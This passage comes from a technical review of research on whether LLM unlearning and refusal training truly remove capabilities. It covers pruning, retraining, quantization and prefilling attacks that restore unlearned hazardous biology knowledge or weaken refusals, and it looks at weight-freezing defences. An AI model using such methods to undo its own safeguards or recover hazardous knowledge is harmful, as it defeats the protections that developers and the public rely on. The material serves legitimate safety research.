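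They also tried choosing the weights to prune using only the cybersecurity forget set, although their models had unlearned biology and cybersecurity together. This variation, which the paper barely discusses, still raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 71% of the loss. The recovered share was 59% to 69% for NPO and 46% to 70% for DPO.

The text used to score these weights contained no hazardous biology, so the scores are unlikely to have supplied the biology answers. Much of what blocks one subject also seems to block the other. That may be because the models unlearned both together, and it might not happen in a model that had unlearned them separately. Biology accuracy could also have guided the threshold search, but choosing among 25 combinations supplies very little information.

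The best evidence on a different model comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU but not NPO or DPO, and attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. The best attack that changed the weights or activations raised the RMU model's score from 26% to 57%, again recovering about 70% of the loss. For every method that preserved general ability, at least one attack recovered more than 30 points.

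One of the paper's attacks trained all the weights, without an adapter, for a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology. This raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points. The paper states that all its retraining took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its appendix lists runs with up to 50 steps and 400 examples.

They deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least according to the Wanda score, without looking for weights connected to unlearning, so their pruning test did not replicate the set-difference experiment. Retraining was much more effective. There is therefore evidence from a second model that retraining can recover unlearned knowledge, but the evidence that a small, targeted deletion can do so for WMDP-Bio still comes from Zephyr-7B.

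Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards, resisted most of the retraining. Its score rose only from 28% to 36%. However, the TAR model had trouble writing fluently and scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of open-ended answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

### How far unlearning resembles safety training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that "existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training" because the same kinds of attack work on both, including pruning, training on harmless data and specially optimised prompts. On WMDP-Bio, the RMU model regained a larger share of its lost accuracy than the DPO model did, both after pruning and after training on ten harmless examples.

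Their early DPO models also give clear evidence of suppression, which was visible without any further change to the weights. One version, trained only with the chat format, scored 28.7% in that format but 46.8% without it, so the training had blocked the knowledge mostly in the chat format. The researchers therefore used both formats to train the final model.

The methods share a weakness but differ in how easily each attack exploits it. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers directly from the models' intermediate layers, the best layer gave 48.2% accuracy for DPO, 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. RMU hid the knowledge best from this test, even though it was the most vulnerable of the three to pruning.

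The NPO and DPO models were also likely to be somewhat similar, because they learned from the same hazardous questions and NPO's objective is DPO's without the preferred answer. Ordinary safety training covers many kinds of request and doesn't usually target the correct letters of a multiple-choice test. Including a model with ordinary safety training would have made the comparison stronger, but such a model might have kept its high WMDP-Bio score, so a different measure would have been needed.

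Łucki and colleagues report that NPO is an important exception and "shows signs of deep unlearning". In biology, the NPO model recovered less than the other two from pruning and from small amounts of retraining. They describe its greater robustness as consistent, although RMU did better when they read the intermediate layers. In cybersecurity, NPO had no clear advantage over DPO. Pruning failed on both, and retraining on five forget-set examples raised both to 40.0%.

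The NPO model's resistance also came with a loss of general ability. Its MMLU score was 52.1%, six points below the original, while RMU lowered the score by only one point. Since guessing scores 25%, NPO removed about 18% of the original model's advantage over guessing. This damage can't fully explain the resistance, because the DPO model lost even more on MMLU and still recovered much more hazardous knowledge.

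Harder training may partly explain the NPO model's resistance. Łucki and colleagues trained it with steps ten times as large as those for DPO, and went through the data three times instead of twice. In the letter-counting models, larger steps were more likely to damage the original skill. The NPO models made by Dang and colleagues kept about four more points on MMLU, and pruning recovered 77% of their lost accuracy. This suggests that the resistance came from how strongly Łucki and colleagues applied NPO rather than from NPO itself, although the two teams' experiments also differed in other ways.

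Later work gives little reason to think NPO reliably removes knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports research suggesting that standard NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning. One response is to train the model so that the unlearning also holds at nearby weights. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested an NPO variant of this kind on a different set of facts and retrained the model on data that did not include them. The model's score on the forgotten facts still rose to 58%.

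NPO sometimes slows recovery. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, ten passes through data that included forgotten examples brought RMU's recovery score to 0.999 and NPO's to 0.820. In Łucki and colleagues' biology tests, pruning restored 31% of what the NPO model had lost, ten retain-set examples restored 66%, and 1,000 restored all of it. If the 1,000-example result reflects knowledge that was already in the weights, the 69% that pruning failed to recover was still there, but pruning could not isolate what was blocking it.

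## Where unlearning writes its changes

SNIP scores can't distinguish weights that store knowledge from weights that block it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used a score that keeps the direction of an effect and compared its values before and after unlearning. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied how DPO reduces toxicity.)

### Less support or more opposition

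Suppose a neuron outputs the number $h$ while a model processes a question, and the model gives the correct answer probability $P$. The neuron's influence on the answer is

$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

A neuron with positive influence supports the answer, and one with negative influence opposes it. Each neuron has a separate score for every token (word or piece of a word) in the text. Yang and colleagues took its highest score as its support and its lowest as its opposition, then averaged two changes over the forget set:

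$$D^+=\text{mean}\big(\max A_{\text{before}}-\max A_{\text{after}}\big),\qquad D^-=\text{mean}\big(\min A_{\text{before}}-\min A_{\text{after}}\big).$$

$D^+$ is the support a neuron has lost, and $D^-$ is the opposition it has gained. Removal should mostly raise $D^+$, while suppression should mostly raise $D^-$. The researchers set changes in the opposite direction to zero and summed each quantity over the neurons where it was largest.

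Their main experiments used Llama-3.2 3B, a model with about three billion weights, and FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities. The model had to unlearn 5% of them, or about 33 questions. For most of the standard methods tested, opposition grew more than support fell. They concluded that unlearning mainly creates "spurious unlearning neurons", which hide a fact while the neurons that encode it stay intact.

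Yang and colleagues looked most closely at gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Support for the fact fell only in the last layers. The new opposition appeared mainly in the query and key parts of the attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others. They suggest that this opposition cuts the connections between tokens that the model needs to recall the fact.

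This resembles the wrapper account from the letter-counting models, where the researchers deleted the wrapper and the skill came back. Yang and colleagues never deleted the opposing neurons to see whether the answers would return, so their evidence that these neurons hide the facts is correlational. A direct test would zero the neurons with the largest $D^-$ and compare the result with zeroing the same number of random neurons.

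### How the comparison can underestimate removal

The influence score also depends on how confident the model is. When $P$ is close to 1, small changes in a neuron's output barely affect $P$, so even an important neuron gets a low score. The same neuron scores higher once unlearning has lowered $P$ to a moderate value.

The toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose it has only two possible answers and turns their scores into probabilities with a softmax, and the wrong answer still scores +0.5. Each part's influence is then its contribution to the correct answer's score multiplied by $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer.

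| State of the model | Knowledge path | Added unit | $P$ | Influence of path | Influence of unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +3 | none | 92% | +0.21 | – |
| Suppression | +3 | −3.2 | 33% | +0.67 | −0.71 |
| Part removal, part suppression | +1 | −1.2 | 33% | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Removal | 0 | none | 38% | 0 | – |

The measure correctly identifies pure suppression and pure removal. But in the mixed case, unlearning has removed two thirds of the knowledge path, and the path's influence has still risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.22, so $D^+$ would be zero and the case would look like pure suppression.

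Something similar may have happened in the real model. Before unlearning, it answered 92% of the forget-set questions correctly, which suggests that it was confident about many of them. The researchers stopped training once accuracy fell to 33%. To their surprise, gradient difference had increased both positive and negative influence, which they interpreted as competition between neurons. In the toy model, however, the path's influence triples under pure suppression without any change to the path. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that unlearning adds opposing influence, but weaker evidence that it leaves the original knowledge intact.

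Yang and colleagues also used a "logit lens", which converts a model's intermediate activations directly into word probabilities. They checked whether these probabilities favoured the correct answer over a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. After gradient difference, accuracy was only about 20% in layers 18 to 27. A model with no information about the answers couldn't score so consistently far below chance, so the model still distinguishes the right answers. It doesn't necessarily do so using its original knowledge, because the unlearning data contained the correct answers and the training itself could have taught the model which words to avoid.

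### Penalising new opposition

If unlearning is fragile because it adds opposition, preventing that opposition should make it more robust. Yang and colleagues tested this with SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference. For each weight $w_i$, they calculate a signed influence $A_i=w_i\,\partial P/\partial w_i$, which is close to a SNIP score without the absolute value. The training objective becomes

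$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{gradient difference}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\left(A_i^{\text{previous step}}-A_i^{\text{this step}}\right)^2,$$

where $I^-$ contains the weights that currently oppose the answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since increasing the opposition now has a cost, training should lower the answer's probability by weakening its support instead. The penalty compares each step only with the previous one, so opposition could still build up slowly.

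The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. They separately retrained the unlearned models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. KLUE in the table below is an earlier method that updates only the 10% of MLP neurons it links most closely to the unwanted facts.

| Method | Retained celebrity facts | After retraining on 10% | After retraining on 30% | After ordinary instructions |
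|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| DPO | 81.5% | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| KLUE | 81.7% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

The original model scored 89.2% on the retained facts. SSIUU stayed closest to that score and also had the lowest accuracy after every kind of retraining.

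Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that each model had answered wrongly, so every model's reported score before retraining was 0%. Because the questions have three options, a model that knew nothing would still rise from 0% towards 33% on these questions if retraining only reshuffled its guesses.

SSIUU's 14.8% therefore doesn't mean that about 15% of the knowledge survived. The model mostly went on giving wrong answers. Nor did any Llama model score above 33.3% after training on ordinary instructions, so that column gives no clear evidence that the facts came back. (With Qwen-2.5 3B, a model of similar size, gradient ascent did reach 63.6% in this test.)

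The samples are also very small. The scores of 68.4%, 52.6% and 14.8% match 13 of 19, 10 of 19 and 4 of 27, although they are averages over three runs. With about 20 questions, the standard error is roughly 11 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also report the highest accuracy reached at any point during retraining, across three learning rates, which raises the scores. Gradient ascent's 68.4% and RMU's 75.5% after retraining on 30% are still well above guessing, but gradient difference's 48.1% might not be.

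KLUE changes only neurons that seem to hold the facts, but accuracy still rose to 57.1%, which suggests that targeting the right neurons isn't enough. Training can make a neuron count against an answer instead of just contributing less to it.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, with a forget set of 40 questions. They scored each answer by how much wording it shared with the correct one, a measure on which an unrelated answer scores about 20%. Retraining on 10% of the forget set recovered 97% of the lost score for RMU, 37% for gradient difference and 19% for SSIUU. Some of this recovery may come from relearning the style of the answers, since shared wording raises the score even when the facts are wrong. A model that had never seen these authors would have been a useful control.

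The comparison between gradient difference and SSIUU is the most informative because the two differ only in the penalty. A weaker penalty also left the model highly vulnerable to retraining, while a stronger one began to damage knowledge the model should have kept. These results give some causal support to the idea that new opposition makes unlearning fragile. But the penalty could also work another way, for example by limiting how far training moves many of the weights.

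### Directions that retraining reverses first

Yang and colleagues looked for changes in individual neurons. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the source of the split forget set in the previous section, instead examines directions in a model's activations. The researchers recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and found their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

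Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. For each component, the researchers measured how much of this change retraining reversed:

$$\text{recovery ratio}=\frac{\text{change reversed by retraining}}{\text{change made by unlearning}}.$$

The ratio was often above 90% for dominant components and much lower for minor ones. A simplified linear analysis of training predicts this pattern. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $T$ is the number of retraining steps, the recovery ratio is about

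$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second.

The researchers' explanation is that dominant components carry features shared by many texts, such as topic and grammar. Retraining on part of the forget set shifts these components in a consistent direction, which also restores them for the rest. Minor components carry details specific to individual texts, so the shifts from different examples tend to cancel out.

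This helps explain why a handful of examples can undo so much unlearning. The same analysis predicts that unlearning's changes will follow the existing variation in the activations, so the pattern doesn't show that unlearning is unusual in where it makes them. Ordinary fine-tuning might well produce a similar pattern, and measuring it would be a useful comparison.

The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the unlearning objective, so that training has to make its changes elsewhere. The researchers added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes MLP outputs on hazardous text perpendicular to their old values. They combined MCU with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates themselves.

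The table shows accuracy on held-out questions from a filtered version of WMDP-Bio. The original model scored 64.0% on them and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 25.9% | 66.7% | 51.9% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 63.7% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
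| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

With the best combination, accuracy stayed close to guessing after 100 passes through the retraining data, with almost no loss on MMLU. With NPO, the knowledge recovered completely, which is further evidence that NPO does not reliably remove it.

For MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU added only 3.3 points. The held-out fifth of the 144 filtered questions has only about 29, so a difference that small could easily be noise. MCU helped RMU more, lowering accuracy after retraining from 47.6% to 39.5%.

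The paper's preferred measure, the rise in accuracy during retraining, can also overstate MCU's benefit. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR cut this rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points on the cybersecurity questions. About half of that reduction came from lower accuracy after retraining, and half from higher accuracy before it.

In a tougher test, the researchers trained the unlearned models to copy the original model's activations on the part of the forget set used for retraining. Accuracy on the held-out biology questions returned to 64.7% for gradient ascent but reached only 28.0% for the best MCU combination. Like some of the tests on Zephyr-7B, this test requires a copy of the original model.

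These results are encouraging, but a change that is hard to reverse may not have removed the knowledge. The theory concerns how quickly retraining restores the activations along each component, and it would apply equally to a change along minor components that blocks the knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Pruning might reveal that knowledge, but the researchers tested only retraining.

### Pruning aimed at no behaviour

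Developers also prune models just to make them smaller, usually by deleting the weights closest to zero or those with the lowest Wanda scores on ordinary text. Neither method uses the forgotten material to choose weights, so if forgotten knowledge returned after this kind of pruning, the choice of weights is very unlikely to have supplied it.

Pruning might restore unlearned knowledge because it can move weights closer to their original values. Suppose a weight was originally $w$ and unlearning changed it by $\delta$. The weight is then $|\delta|$ away from its original value, and setting it to zero makes that distance $|w|$. Pruning therefore brings the weight closer to its original value only when $|w|$ is smaller than $|\delta|$. For example, if $w$ is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.003, pruning undoes most of the change. If $w$ is 0.02, pruning moves the weight much further from its original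 value than unlearning did. General pruning should therefore work best when unlearning blocks the knowledge by changing weights that were almost zero. It could also work if the block is easier for pruning to disrupt than the knowledge behind it.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that rounding a model's weights to four bits, another way to compress it, raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that models retain from 21% to 83%. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that many unlearning changes are too small to survive the rounding.

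There is less evidence for general pruning. Che and colleagues found it much less effective than retraining. *TRACE* (2026), which is mainly about reconstructing forgotten text by comparing a model before and after unlearning, includes a small pruning test. The researchers used NPO to make Llama-2-7B unlearn some text, pruned the model by Wanda score, and measured its perplexity on that text. Pruning 10% of the weights raised perplexity slightly, from 16.07 to 17.50, but pruning 30% lowered it to 13.58 and pruning 50% lowered it to 5.07.

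The researchers say that pruning compromised the unlearning, and the block seems to have weakened. But the pruned model's perplexity of about 5 is also roughly what an unmodified Llama-2-7B achieves on ordinary English it hasn't memorised. The pruned model may no longer suppress the text but still be unable to reproduce it. Perplexity scores for the original model and for one never trained on the text would help settle this.

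In *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn some of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, then asked for the name of one born in Baghdad in 1934. The unlearned model gave a wrong name, but after pruning it gave the right one. Since the author is invented, the model must have learned the name from TOFU.

The Baghdad example is only one question, though. Wang and colleagues also report that three unlearning methods performed worse as the share of pruned weights rose, using three kinds of pruning, but their aggregate score doesn't show how many forgotten answers returned. They attribute the decline to a pruned model having fewer weights left for unlearning to adjust. This makes sense if pruning comes before unlearning, but it can't explain the Baghdad example, where pruning came afterwards.

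*Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning?*, a two-week student project, has better controls, on a smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B. It measures the average probability a model gives to correct answers about the forgotten TOFU authors. This was 0.881 for the model trained on all the authors and 0.116 for one never trained on the forgotten ones. NPO had lowered it only to 0.209, so some knowledge was probably still accessible before any pruning.

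Pruning the smallest 20% of the weights recovered 42% of what NPO had removed. For the other two unlearning methods, both relatives of NPO and DPO, recovery was at most 3% wherever the model still worked. Pruning 50% or more of the weights destroyed the model's general ability. The project also used SVD to drop the least important 1% of the ranks in the weight matrices. This untargeted low-rank edit roughly halved the model's general ability and made the forgotten answers even less likely.

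Even after the 42% recovery, the pruned NPO model still failed to produce the forgotten names, book titles or awards in a check of 20 questions. Pruning had made the right answers more likely when the test supplied them, but not likely enough for the model to generate them itself.

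## Whether freezing the critical weights protects a model

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer should be able to protect it by freezing them, which means holding them at their old values while the rest of the model trains. This would be useful because fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the training data are harmless. Freezing can also show whether keeping these weights is enough to preserve refusal, whereas pruning can show that refusal depends on them.

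### Freezing up to two thirds of Llama 2

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-chat 7B on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They then measured attack success on plain harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
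| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The percentages in the first column appear to be shares of the whole model. The matrices the researchers scored hold about 96% of its weights, so freezing the top 10% of each row would freeze 9.61% of the model, and freezing the top 70% would freeze 67.27%.

The second row is the most informative because training on ten harmless examples weakened refusals as much with the smallest freeze as with nothing frozen. The pruning that had raised plain attack success to 92% deleted only weights from the top 5% for safety. If both experiments used the same scores, the smallest freeze covered all of those weights.

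When the attack used ten examples, freezing more of the model lowered its success rate from 53% to 23%, a drop much larger than the sampling error on 100 test requests. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the model lowered the success rate by only five points, which could be noise.

Even the benefit with ten examples may have little to do with the frozen weights being critical to safety. Freezing two thirds of the weights leaves about 2.2 billion to train, so the model may just have changed less. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen weights would have tested this, but Wei and colleagues report no such control. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned from the Alpaca examples, and a freeze that preserves refusals by preventing the model from learning would be no use to a developer.

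They tested only single weights, because the projections from ActSVD offer no easy way to freeze a direction.

### Routes around the frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the safety mechanism. The idea comes from the GPT-2 study by Lee, Bai and colleagues, in which DPO bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it. In Llama 2, fine-tuning would likewise leave the refusal mechanism in place but bypass it.

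A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is higher than its compliance score. An earlier layer sends a harm signal of 1, a frozen weight multiplies it by 3, and the compliance score is 1, so the model refuses by 3 to 1. Training can get around the frozen weight in two ways:

| | Harm signal | Frozen weight | Refusal score | Compliance score | Result |
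|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| Earlier layers change | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | Complies |
| Other weights favour compliance | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | Complies |

Deleting the weight would also end the refusal, by reducing its score to 0. So the weight can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient, and the pruning and freezing results don't contradict each other.

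Wei and colleagues did not look inside the fine-tuned models for such routes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined what harmless fine-tuning changes, but without freezing any weights. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success from 6.2% to 75.4%. A language model judged the answers, so this result doesn't depend on a list of refusal phrases.

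They also gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This lowered attack success to zero, but training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%. They used the logit lens to compare the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word at the start of each answer. Before the Alpaca training, the refusal word scored higher in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and finished higher. This looks like the last row of the example above.

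Guo and colleagues argue that the change happens mainly in the final layer. When they copied the final layer's activations from the model before Alpaca training into the model after it, they recovered 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance. But this is weak evidence about where the change happened, because after the final layer the model only converts its activations into word scores. Copying those activations should therefore restore almost the whole gap even if the damage began much earlier.

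The recovery experiments give some further support to the idea that refusal was overridden rather than erased. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on just ten safety examples returned attack success to zero, which would be hard to explain if the model could no longer recognise harmful requests. However, a model that had started to refuse everything would also score zero, and multiple-choice tests of general ability wouldn't show this.

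### Freezing whole units

Li and Kim reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). They divide a model's units into four types. Safety-critical units matter to refusal, utility-critical units to ordinary tasks, complex units to both, and redundant units to neither. They find that only about 1.3% of units are safety-critical and that freezing a somewhat larger set preserves the safeguard during fine-tuning.

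This seems hard to reconcile with the Llama 2 results, where freezing two thirds of the model gave almost no protection against training on 100 examples. The most obvious difference is that Li and Kim froze whole units, while Wei and colleagues froze scattered weights. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row, so even their largest freeze would leave about 1,230 trainable weights in a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights. No neuron in the scored matrices was completely frozen, so training could still change what each one responded to.

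A completely frozen unit always gives the same output for the same input, which removes one way of changing the safeguard. Training can still change the unit's input or strengthen a competing signal, as in the example above. Freezing whole units may therefore make a bypass slower to learn without making it impossible. This could explain the disagreement, but only a direct comparison would settle it. That comparison would train copies of the same model on the same data, with the same number of weights frozen in each copy. The frozen weights would be scattered in one copy, grouped in safety-related units in another, and grouped in random units in a third. It would also check that each copy had learned the new task equally well.

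The training data could also account for some of the difference. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on each of two sets of 100 Alpaca examples and had a language model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The original model scored 1.11. Random examples raised the score to 1.76, while examples that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to weaken safety raised it to 3.70. A freeze that protects a model against random examples might therefore fail against the selected ones.

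The loss of safety from training also varies between models. In the same study, training all the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised harmfulness only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama-3.2-3B, but from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3-1.7B. The results of a freezing experiment should therefore include how far safety falls without the freeze, because a low attack success rate with frozen units is evidence of protection only if the same training would otherwise have made the model unsafe.

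Wei and colleagues again used the phrase rule, which may have inflated the absolute rates in their table. But the rule is unlikely to explain why freezing made so little difference, because they applied it to both the frozen and unfrozen models.

### A theory of how training drifts into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why avoiding safety-critical directions may not work. Their theory treats all of a model's weights as one long list $\theta$, so fine-tuning traces a path through a space with billions of dimensions. A direction is sensitive if a small step along it greatly changes the probabilities that the model gives to safe responses. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures this sensitivity. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

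$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta .$$

Springer and colleagues argue that unrelated training can affect the weight directions to which a model is most sensitive, even if there are only a few, because training doesn't move in a straight line. A random step would almost always miss those few directions, since in a model with $n$ weights it has on average only a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length in any fixed set of $d$ directions.

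A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the mechanism. Both start at zero. Only $y$ matters to safety, and the loss for the new task is $-x-\kappa xy$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. At the start, the task gives training a reason to increase $x$ and no reason to change $y$, so the first step looks perfectly safe. But once $x$ has grown, increasing $y$ also reduces the loss. After a short training time $t$,

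$$x\approx t,\qquad y\approx \tfrac12\kappa t^2 .$$

If safety falls by $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, the damage after training time $t$ is about $\tfrac18\lambda\kappa^2t^4$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so it is tiny at first and then appears suddenly, even though the underlying change is smooth.

Springer and colleagues generalise this example and call the result the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts: safety is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space, the first training step almost completely avoids them, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path towards them. In the example, the constant $\kappa$ supplies that curvature.

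The theory also assumes that the original model is optimal for the safety behaviour, that the loss changes smoothly, and that training takes infinitely small steps close to the starting point. An appendix replaces the optimality assumption with a weaker one, that safety falls by at least the amount the Fisher formula gives, apart from a small error.

The proof has a gap because its lower bound on the damage is a term of order $t^4$ minus an error that could be of order $t^3$. For small $t$, the error can be much larger than the $t^4$ term, so the bound can be negative. The two-weight example still shows that the mechanism is possible, but the general proof doesn't establish that safety must decline with the fourth power of training time.

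Nobody has directly measured the bending in a real model, either. Springer and colleagues found that safety sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, which supports the first part of their condition. They also calculated how far each completed weight change overlapped with these directions. For full fine-tuning, a larger overlap generally went with more harmful answers, although the selected Alpaca examples were an exception. That pattern could appear whether training moved into the sensitive directions immediately or curved into them later. For LoRA, the overlap score didn't reliably predict harm.

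Springer and colleagues describe the decline as inevitable, but this applies only when all three parts of the condition hold. In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness was 1.11 before LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics and 1.10 after. Zhang et al.'s projection method also kept harmful answers rare while Llama 2 learned mathematics. Springer and colleagues think such projections protect a model only temporarily unless developers update them as the sensitive directions change.

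### What the theory implies for a freeze

In the two-weight example, freezing $y$ works because $y$ stays at zero however strongly the curvature pushes on it. A hard freeze is therefore different from merely starting in a safe direction, and the theory doesn't show that freezing the weights must fail.

Training can still move a model along a sensitive direction after the most important weights are frozen, because such directions usually combine many weights. Suppose the sensitive direction is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and a developer freezes the first weight, which contributes more to it. Training can still change the second weight, and 0.6 of each such step lies along the sensitive direction. The damage is proportional to the square of that component, so a step in the second weight does 36% as much damage as an equally long step along the sensitive direction.

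In a large model, many unfrozen weights could each contribute a little. This would help explain why freezing most of Llama 2 wasn't enough to protect it, but nobody has measured how much of its sensitive subspace the frozen weights covered.

Sensitive directions can also move during training, since a weight that hardly affects refusal at first may become important after other weights change. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they used the same kind of Fisher matrix to measure the largest sensitivity of one MLP matrix in the last layer. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made this sensitivity 11.2 times as large for refusals, while comparable training made it only 1.2 times as large for science questions. These figures don't show whether the direction of the sensitivity changed too. Another reason for caution is that Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of alignment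 training also carried useful learning.

A developer could respond by recalculating the sensitive directions during training and updating the protection. But protecting more of the model leaves less of it free to learn the new task.

### Who controls the training

Freezing only works if whoever trains the model keeps the weights frozen. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service can enforce this, because it runs the training and keeps the weights on its own computers. Wei and colleagues mention such services as one reason to worry about harmless fine-tuning. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train all of them.

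Freezing all the original weights wouldn't be enough, because a LoRA adapter leaves them fixed but can still cancel the effect of a protected weight. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, attack success was 2.4% after 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after 5,000. With full fine-tuning, it was 75.4% and 71.2%, respectively. Li and Kim, however, found LoRA worse for safety than full fine-tuning, so it isn't a dependable safeguard even for a developer with good intentions. A service that relies on freezing would also have to restrict what an adapter can add to the protected weights.

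## Pruning the capability instead of the safeguard

In the refusal and unlearning experiments, researchers deleted weights that stop a model from giving an answer. Pruning can also delete weights that help produce the answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried this with answers to harmful requests.

If an answer appears after a deletion, the knowledge behind it was probably still in the model. The disappearance of an answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the knowledge or only the means of expressing it.

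### A score that keeps the sign

Orgad and colleagues used a method similar to the one in the Llama 2 study, which combined SNIP scores with the set difference, but they dropped the absolute value. Each weight's score is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the error on a harmful answer, $W_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$, the same product used to pick out neurons in the letter-counting models. A weight with a negative score supports the harmful answer, because deleting it should make the answer less probable, while a weight with a positive score opposes it. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores.

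In the toy model, the knowledge weight now scores $-3g$ and the blocking weight $+3.2g$, so the method can tell them apart.

Because the researchers averaged the signed scores over many examples, opposite effects on different answers cancel out. The averaged score therefore favours weights that play the same role in many harmful answers. This helps to find a shared mechanism, if one exists, but may miss weights that matter for only a few requests.

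To find the weights to spare, the researchers kept the absolute value of each score, because a weight with a large effect on ordinary answers is worth protecting whether its score is positive or negative. They scored the weights on 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, answered by a version of each model with its refusals disabled, and on 412 ordinary instructions.

When the researchers instead deleted weights that oppose harmful answers, the models became more harmful. This reduced refusals about as well as the 2024 method, which deletes roughly 2,600 times as many weights. So the 150 million weights deleted from Llama 2 may reflect the imprecision of the unsigned score more than the number of weights refusal depends on.

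### Harmful answers after pruning

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with about 14 and 32 billion weights. The paper puts the deleted share at about 0.0005% of all weights, which would be 40,000 in the Llama model. (The thresholds for harmful answers select 0.004% of the weights in Llama and 0.001% or less in the Qwen models, before the method spares any of them.)

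StrongREJECT, a classifier, scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. The score depends on how specific an answer is as well as whether the model complied, so nonsense is less likely to count as harmful than under the phrase rule. But a model that refuses more often also gets a lower score, and pruning did increase refusals. The most informative tests therefore disabled refusals first and also used prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

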